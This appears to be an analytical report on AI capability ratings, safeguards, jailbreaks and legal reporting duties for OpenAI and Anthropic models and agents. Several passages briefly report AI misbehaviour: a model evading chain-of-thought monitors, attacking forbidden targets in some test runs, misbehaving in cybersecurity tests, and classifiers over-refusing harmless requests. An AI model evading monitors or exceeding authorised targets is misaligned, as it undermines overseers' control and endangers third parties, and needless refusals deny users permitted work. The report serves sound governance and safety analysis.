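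Besides the new permission rules, OpenAI extended Astra's misalignment monitor to dots and adapted "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. It kept the same misuse safeguards and confirmed that they worked about as well in dots as in Codex, blocking 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both.

OpenAI didn't retest capability. This was harmless in cybersecurity, where Astra already had the highest rating, but in biology a higher rating was still possible. The appendix also has no assessment of AI self-improvement, the only area in which Astra was rated below High. OpenAI wrote that persistence and multi-agent setups "are not new", and its testers had already given Astra plenty of time, tools and subagents in cybersecurity. Perhaps a dot can't do anything dangerous that Astra couldn't do in those tests. Still, OpenAI's framework requires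 it to consider significant new features, and a sentence explaining why these couldn't raise the biology and self-improvement ratings would have been enough.

### When OpenAI trains the model further

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life sciences research that it released to approved organisations in June. Dots run on Astra itself, whereas GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with further training on biology, which changed its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) assesses the model separately and gives it its own High designation in biology, below Critical.

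Only the biology assessment was entirely new. OpenAI found that the model was no more capable at cybersecurity than GPT-5.5, and it reused GPT-5.5's result for AI self-improvement because the extra training was unrelated to that area. Dividing the work this way is sensible if developers can predict which abilities a round of training will affect.

The specialist model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except one on troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored 63.2% on practical laboratory questions, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hadn't trained it on virology or on creating biological threats, and it did worse on those subjects than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer.

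Its safeguards were very different from GPT-5.5's, although both models were rated High. OpenAI trained it to refuse biology questions only if they were malicious, not because they were sophisticated, and did not use automatic monitors to block answers in real time. The company relied mainly on vetting organisations, which had to show that they did legitimate research, had proper oversight, and could control which staff used the model. OpenAI still monitored for misuse and could withdraw access. A High rating guarantees that OpenAI has approved some set of safeguards, but readers can't tell from the rating alone whether a dangerous answer would be blocked.

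OpenAI followed a similar pattern with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it trained to find software flaws while attacking only authorised targets. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported in November that the model had its own Critical rating and was available only to selected customers in Daybreak Red. By default, these customers could reach it over the API only from approved networks. OpenAI tested the model by giving it a hard assignment surrounded by easy but forbidden targets. Without safety instructions, it attacked the forbidden targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

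Riley also reported that neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. This is another reason to read the Critical rating as a judgment about what these models can probably do, given Astra's successes elsewhere, rather than proof that they can defeat any well-defended system.

### GPT-6.2 and the UK institute's test

Astra's successor arrived less than three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its ratings:

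| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released externally with a High rating in AI self-improvement. Sol, the cheaper model, moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity in eight weeks, so a customer cannot infer which rating applies from the name "Sol" or from its place below Astra in the range.

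Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement, but doubted that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most". In some tests, the new Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitors better than the old one. OpenAI also found that both new models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, and adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests.

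On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the first results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. The range simulates a company network with much stronger security than those in the institute's earlier ranges. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its design went through a security review and nobody deliberately planted a way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers didn't intend.

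GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. No human helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation.

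Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The error's effect is hard to judge, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the extra access wasn't enough by itself. The absence of defenders may matter more, since an alert company would have time to notice a five-hour attack.

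Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for checking a model-level designation, but a company can't use the result to judge how much danger it faces from ordinary Astra users, who were refused nearly all help with exploits in OpenAI's own tests. The institute did not run GPT-6.2 Sol on the range, so its results provide no outside check on the cheaper model's new Critical rating.

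## Anthropic's designations: one rating for the model, different releases around it

OpenAI rated the GPT-6 Astra model and then varied what different users could do with it. Anthropic had worked this way for longer. It put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection in May 2025, two months before OpenAI applied its first High designation in biology to "this launch" of ChatGPT agent. In 2026, Anthropic began releasing one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards for each.

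### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Early versions defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic called the protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. So "ASL-3" strictly refers to a set of safeguards, though people also use it for a model that has them. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

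Each level had a deployment standard, against misuse, and a security standard, against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company's announcement about Opus 4, gives the difference between the two levels then in use:

| Level | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests about CBRN weapons | Defences against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights |
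| ASL-3 | Stronger defences against CBRN misuse, suited to sophisticated attackers outside governments | Defences against theft by the same kind of attacker |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to "deploy or store a model" in two cases. In the first, the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 was appropriate. In the second, the model had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones. Because the rule covered storage, a model could need ASL-3 protection before any product used it.

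### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model needed it. The company had earlier concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could stay at ASL-2, but it thought that models in the near future might not, so it started preparing. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's full report on the safeguards, presents Opus 4 as the first deployment under the new standard. Acting early let staff test and refine the protections before they were sure to need them. OpenAI made the same argument for gpt-5-thinking in August 2025.

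By Anthropic's own summary, its policy required it to move up a level if it had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. It had not determined that for Opus 4, so it had to either apply ASL-3 or delay the launch until the assessment was finished. Anthropic understated this requirement when it called the decision proactive and pointed out that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure a model required.

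The announcement contains no test scores. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time of the launch, cites a TIME article for a more specific reason, that safety evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. This is consistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic also reserved the option to remove or loosen the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

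The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, automatic filters that check what users send to the model and what it writes back. Anthropic trained them on synthetic harmful and harmless conversations about CBRN weapons, and they could block an answer in real time. They were meant only to stop extended help with making a weapon from start to finish, and the universal jailbreaks that could extract it. Anthropic didn't try to stop a user from learning the chemical formula for sarin, or to block every jailbreak that works on a single question.

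Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower offline checks, a bug bounty and partners who share threat intelligence. When someone found a new jailbreak, it planned to generate similar ones and train a new classifier on them. It reported that the classifiers could substantially reduce successful jailbreaks with a moderate amount of extra computation, but the announcement gives no figures for the reduction or the computation.

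Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were ten megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than two days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary, and it still had work to do on more sophisticated insider threats.

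Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, and RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reported that Sonnet 4 did not require the higher safeguards. Someone whose question Opus 4's classifiers blocked could therefore try Sonnet 4, much as a ChatGPT user could try the fast model in GPT-5. But Anthropic's policy let it deploy Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds, so the lower level implied a judgment about Sonnet 4, while OpenAI's silence about gpt-5-main in biology did not imply as definite a judgment about that model.

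### Did ASL-3 apply on every surface?

Anthropic described the ASL-3 protections as belonging to Opus 4, and its announcement doesn't address the chat app, the API and the coding tool Claude Code separately. The natural reading is that the designation covered all three, since the policy governed the deployment of a model and the classifiers worked on inputs and outputs, which all three have.

Companies that resell Claude through their own cloud services, such as Amazon and Google, are the hardest case, because both the classifiers and the protection of the weights have to work there as well. Anthropic's announcement doesn't address this.

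However, Anthropic wrote in a summary of the ASL-3 safeguards that it gave some users access to models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. The designation and the security controls applied to the weights, but one of the main safeguards depended on the user. With Fable and Mythos, that exemption later became a separate release.

### The policy after February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and seems to be the current text. It moves the AI Safety Levels to notes in an appendix, and its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance.

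The thresholds still concern models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, restates the two for chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. |
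| CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a *novel* weapon. |

Anthropic assesses overall risk for all its models together, rather than for each one, in a risk report it publishes periodically. The system card for each new model then explains what that model changes. The August 2026 report covered the company's models and actions up to 15 July. A company-wide assessment can reflect changes in risk that no threshold for a single model would capture. For example, incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain about its models in general, and it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

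### One model, two releases

In spring 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model too disruptive for public release, and only a handful of organisations could use it. Less than three months later, on 9 June, the company released a public version with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) described it and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model.

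The current pair arrived on 9 November. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company calls them "the same underlying model". They are therefore one model under two sets of safeguards:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared with Mythos 5.2 | Shared with Fable 5.2 |
| Safeguards in biology and cybersecurity | Strong | More permissive |
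| Who can use it | All users | Organisations that Anthropic approves through its Life Sciences or Cyber Verification Program |
| Price per million tokens (pieces of text) | $8 in, $40 out | $8 in, $40 out |

It is less clear which safeguards are missing for Mythos users. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reported that Mythos 5.2 has none of Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards. In the September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 once as having "more permissive safeguards" and once as having none. The card's account of the access programmes suggests the first description is right for customers. A vetted biology laboratory got relaxed biology safeguards, and relaxed cybersecurity safeguards were to follow "in the near future" through the other programme. The second description fits the tests, where Anthropic wanted to see what the model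 could do without safeguards.

Claude Security is a third way to use these weights. It runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic offers it to every company on its Enterprise plan, including those that haven't qualified for Mythos itself. Those companies get some of the model's hacking ability, but only through a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic has already tested the weights, so the product doesn't need a new capability rating, but someone still has to check that customers can't use the scanner for other purposes.

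Some protection still varies by surface. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat site, the safety instructions it adds there improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A developer who calls the model over the API with different instructions wouldn't automatically get that improvement. But VKTR, a trade publication, reported in June that Anthropic would keep all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, both on its own surfaces and on other companies'. The records help Anthropic spot attacks spread over many requests.

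### One set of findings

Anthropic states the threshold findings once. For the 5.1 pair, it based them on Mythos 5.1, partly using an earlier helpful-only version. They apply equally to Fable 5.1 because its weights are identical.

On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.59 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for experts. In a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test is closely related to real biological success and plans to drop it.

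In the card's summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", which reads like a finding. The detailed chapter instead describes a precautionary designation. Anthropic writes there that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has treated comparable models conservatively. It also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. That is a reasonable use of staff time, but readers learn less about how dangerous the model is.

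For CB-2, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any Claude model a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it made errors that people without expertise tended to carry forward. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2 but kept the wider restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had introduced with the previous pair, so Fable's biology safeguards go further than the rating requires.

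The 5.2 card seems to follow the same pattern. The passages that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from its biology chapter concern only Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had operational problems that came from "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily from the model. Even a model-level rating depends on tests run through a product, and a poorly designed product can make the model look less capable than it is.

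### What the arrangement makes easier

Anthropic can change Fable's safeguards without reassessing what the model can do. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocks had hit harmless questions. Fable 5 still refused dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic only had to argue that the remaining safeguards were good enough, whereas a developer that rated each product separately might have had to argue that the looser version was a less dangerous product, or a new one.

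A single rating per model also avoids the confusion that surrounded OpenAI's fast models. Fable clearly shares Mythos's rating, and a new product such as Claude Security starts with a known rating. The security controls also suit this approach, since there is only one set of weights to protect.

But because Fable shares its weights with Mythos, a user who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to give to more than a few organisations. Soon after the June launch, US export controls forced the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, and that the models returned around 1 July with a new classifier in Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The vetted Mythos customers also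 lost access, although the fix was to Fable's safeguards.

### What it costs ordinary users

When Fable's classifiers stop a request, a weaker Claude model can take over. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes how users decided in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. The model's weights hadn't changed, but a classifier was passing some of the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

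Anthropic says the false alarms are partly deliberate. The 5.1 model was better at hacking than any model the company had released before, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers. It acknowledged that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. They did so less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic now lets people at every level of access search source code for vulnerabilities, which removes one of the more annoying restrictions for defenders.

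The handover also complicates the claim that one set of findings covers both releases. In June, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. The two releases do share weights, but a Fable user sometimes gets an answer from a different model, the fallback. This mattered little for alignment in June, since Anthropic had found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 similarly well behaved. It may matter more for resisting attacks. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 release happened on the fallback model. If so, testing only the main weights would have made Fable look safer than it was. Anthropic notes which configuration it used for each test, and the September card has a section on the effects of the fallback.

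Mowshowitz partly defended the arrangement in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable came with extra conditions, but nobody had to use it, and Opus 4.8 remained available on the old terms. A customer who can't accept 30-day retention or frequent interruptions can choose a weaker model with fewer such conditions.

### Mowshowitz's objections to the ratings

Mowshowitz doesn't object to giving Fable and Mythos a single rating, but he criticizes how Anthropic arrives at it. He wrote in November that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He thought this mostly led to good decisions, and he agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. But Anthropic hasn't specified what score would have put the model over that threshold, and he doubted that its methods would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Wrongly rating the weights below CB-2 is more serious when one rating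 covers every release, because no separate assessment of Fable or Claude Security would be likely to correct the mistake.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers models that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including its own. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model wasn't close to replacing its research staff, especially the senior ones. Shortly before the 5.2 release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic again decided that its new model had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed outright.

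METR's central estimate is 1.9, and faster research doesn't necessarily produce equally fast progress, so Anthropic's conclusion could be correct. But it would be hard to defend under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, which required a model to be *sufficiently far* below a threshold. The estimate is only slightly below 2, and the true value might be 3. Fable's safeguards don't reduce this risk either, because the people whose work is accelerating are Anthropic's own staff.

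## What the law counts as a new model

When OpenAI launched dots on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reused the model's existing rating. Even if a company's own policy allows this, the company also has to consider whether the launch restarts any legal duty to assess the model, publish a safety report or notify an authority. A launch that leaves the weights unchanged probably doesn't restart these duties by itself under California's law, and probably won't under New York's when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It often does under the European Union's code of practice, because the code treats new tools and new uses as possible reasons to reopen an assessment.

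### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions. Switching on a parallel reasoning mode therefore can't bring a model under the law, and a model trained with less computation isn't covered, however capable it is.

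A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report.

The bill doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain, in the safety frameworks they publish, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each company largely sets its own test.

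The bill's other definitions suggest that adding a browser is not a modification. The rule on counting computation lists "material modifications" alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change the model's weights. The bill also defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That list separates modification from combination, and adding a browser to a model looks like combination.

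There is also a case for the broader reading, though I think the narrower one is more likely to win, because "substantially modified" is an odd description of unchanged weights. The bill defines an AI model as a "system that varies in its level of autonomy", which describes an agent fairly well. Its list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so letting a model run unattended bears directly on the legislature's concerns. The bill also requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes.

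The duty to assess may work differently. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model or use one extensively in-house. This clause doesn't require the model to be new or modified. If launching an agent counts as deploying the model again, the developer might have to review its safeguards without having to publish a new report. But the bill only requires the company to describe its approach and follow it, so the extent of any review depends on what the company promised.

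Other duties don't depend on launches. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whichever product was involved. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. If a company assessed an agent its staff were already using, the next summary would include that assessment.

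California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers. The review doesn't have to cover "deploy" or "substantially modified", so it could easily leave the question about agents unanswered.

### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier model and of deployment, and requires a transparency report for the same new or "substantially modified" models. Both states' laws should therefore treat an agent built on a model whose weights haven't changed the same way, at least at first.

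California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the question of when a model is substantially modified, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" that question. Because of this difference in wording, a vague sentence might be enough in California but not in New York.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so launching an agent wouldn't normally require a new one.

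The office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could use these powers to clarify when an agent counts as a modified model, but it is still very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on the office's first full-time employee in September. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in November that the attorney general was setting up a separate team to enforce the law.

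Whether anyone must publish a report also depends on who builds the agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. If a start-up uses a model through an API and adds the browser itself, the start-up has no duty to publish a report, and the model's developer has launched nothing new. California's definition of a frontier developer has the same effect.

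### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between AI models and the AI systems that people build with them. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays generality, can do a wide range of tasks, and can be integrated into many other systems. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

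Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models "and not AI systems". But a provider that signs the code agrees to consider the software around the model and the computation available when the model runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. An agent can therefore change the assessment of the model it uses, though the chapter does not regulate the agent separately.

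Before putting a model on the market, a signatory assesses it fully and writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report describes the versions of the model on offer and how the signatory expects people to use them. It must also justify the signatory's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances (roughly, what its tools and permissions let it do) through further training, "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Another is a material change in how the provider uses the model or integrates it into AI systems. The code therefore covers new agents and new reasoning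 modes, even if the weights stay the same.

It is less clear whether every such change requires an update. On a literal reading, a material change in tools is itself a listed ground for one. But the main rule concerns the justification, and a provider could argue that adding a browser doesn't undermine a safety argument that already assumed one. The second reading seems more sensible, since signatories also needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate under the code.

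The timing is uncertain too. If the reason for the update is "a deliberate change to a model", the provider must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it only has to update the report within a reasonable time. The code lists access to tools among changes to the model's capabilities and affordances, which suggests adding a browser is a change to the model. But it lists integration into AI systems separately, and a provider could describe its agent as an integration instead.

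Even a provider that decides no update is necessary has to monitor the model inside its own AI systems. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. A provider would have difficulty claiming this exception after giving the model a browser.

The code requires less work for closely related models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller models, it can reuse much of the Opus safety argument for them.

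### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI keeps its legal commitments separate from its Preparedness Framework, which may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework for California's law.

The legal framework applies to the models that California and the EU regulate, so its scope depends on their computing thresholds. The Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, and its scope clause can cover a new agent built on an old model. OpenAI's clearest promise to assess a new agent is therefore in the document it has separated from its legal obligations.

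This separation may not be complete. California defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". A regulator could argue that both are binding, but OpenAI would have a good reply, since the law requires one framework and the company has identified which one.

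OpenAI doesn't explain in the legal framework when it considers a model "substantially modified", although California requires an explanation. The closest passage describes when the company updates its Model Reports, but it applies only to models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also says it runs lighter tests when it releases "an updated model" or thinks a model's risks may have changed. OpenAI could argue that these passages are enough, but a reader can't tell from either one whether a new agent would need a transparency report.

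OpenAI's version of the EU rule is also narrower than the original, since it mentions new uses and integrations only where they materially increase risk. For changes in capability, it mentions further training but not extra tools or computation. These are only examples, so OpenAI hasn't ruled out an update for a new browser. However, its exception to the six-month update requires only that the model's *capabilities* haven't materially changed, so OpenAI might skip an update after adding tools that changed the model's affordances. The code wouldn't allow OpenAI to skip the update on that ground.

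### Why loose wording matters

In California, a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue in California, and New York's Act also gives private citizens no right to sue.

Under these rules, an imprecise sentence in a company's framework can become a legal question. Suppose a company promises to test "every deployment" that might reach a threshold, then launches an agent on an old model without testing it. The company has broken the law if "deployment" means each product, but not if it means the first release of the model. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex similarly depended on how to read a few words in OpenAI's framework.

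OpenAI's legal framework has some of this looseness too. In one sentence, OpenAI describes tests of whether "a model's systemic risks" reach a new tier, then says the scores indicate that "a deployment" may have reached a threshold. An attorney general deciding whether a new agent needed those tests would have to choose whether to go by "model" or "deployment".

A company can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its reading was reasonable. California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither state extends that exemption to a breach of the framework itself. A company could therefore be penalized for a launch that breached its framework, even if the exemption covered its statements about the launch.

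The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in general. OpenAI could violate the ban by wrongly announcing that it had followed its Preparedness Framework, even if that framework isn't the legally binding one.

### One launch under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code releases a model in March 2027. All three sets of rules cover the model, and the developer publishes everything they require. In October, it launches an agent that runs on the same weights, has a browser, and can run unattended for days.

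| Does the duty begin again? | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Yes, if the new abilities undermine the original safety justification |
| Publish | Probably not | Probably not, unless the new office adds a rule | An updated summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
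| Report to an authority | No new filing for the launch itself | No new filing for the launch itself | If there is an update, access for the AI Office within five business days of its approval |

In the EU, the answer depends mostly on what the developer did in March. If it tested the model with a browser over several days and explained why the risks were acceptable, the October launch may add little that this justification doesn't cover. If it tested only short chats, the justification probably doesn't cover an unattended agent. The developer might even have stated in its March report that the justification would fail if the model ran unattended for long periods, which would make the launch an explicit ground for an update.

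The answer could change in the two American states if the developer also fine-tuned the model to use the browser better. OpenAI, for example, gave ChatGPT agent's model its own training. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and both laws mention it as a type of modification, so the developer would have a much harder time arguing that it hadn't modified the model. Whether the modification was "substantial" would still depend largely on the developer's own framework. Two equally capable agents could therefore have different reporting duties because one developer used training and the other used better software.

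## Does designation by product fit commitments written around models?

A developer can reasonably vary its safeguards by product, but the capability rating they are based on works better when assigned to the model. The seven cases are weaker evidence for product-level ratings than they first seem, because in most of them the designated release differed from the most similar release in its weights as well as its tools or users.

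| What the developer designated | Closest release without that rating | Different weights? | What else differed | What the safeguards covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (High, biology) | o3 | Yes, by an undisclosed amount | Browser, terminal and connectors | All of the agent's traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking (High, biology) | gpt-5-main | Apparently, since OpenAI lists them as separate models | Time spent reasoning | The full, pro and mini reasoning models |
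| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (CBRN alert) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost certainly, after extra training | Parallel thinking | Deep Think, and possibly Pro |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (High, cybersecurity) | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | Coding software and its users | Codex at first, with an API release planned |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (High, biology and cybersecurity) | GPT-5.3 Instant | Apparently | OpenAI tested it at an effort setting that users did not get | Instant as released, at low effort |
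| GPT-6 Astra (Critical, cybersecurity) | GPT-6 Sol, rated High | Apparently | Price | Staff use before launch, then public use, with more help for vetted defenders |
| Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 (one shared rating) | None on these weights | No | Classifiers and users | Theft protection for both, strict classifiers for Fable |

### Which cases involve one set of weights?

The published documents don't show any developer giving one set of weights two different ratings. ChatGPT agent is the most likely exception, because OpenAI never disclosed how much its model differed from o3. Google gave Deep Think additional training, although it looks like just a setting, so the company couldn't simply apply its findings about Gemini 2.5 Pro to the new weights.

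Four pairs of releases shared weights: gpt-5-thinking and its pro setting, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and dots, and Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Each pair also shared a rating, but OpenAI ran separate tests on GPT-5.5 Pro where it thought parallel computation might change the risk, and Anthropic gave Fable stricter classifiers than Mythos.

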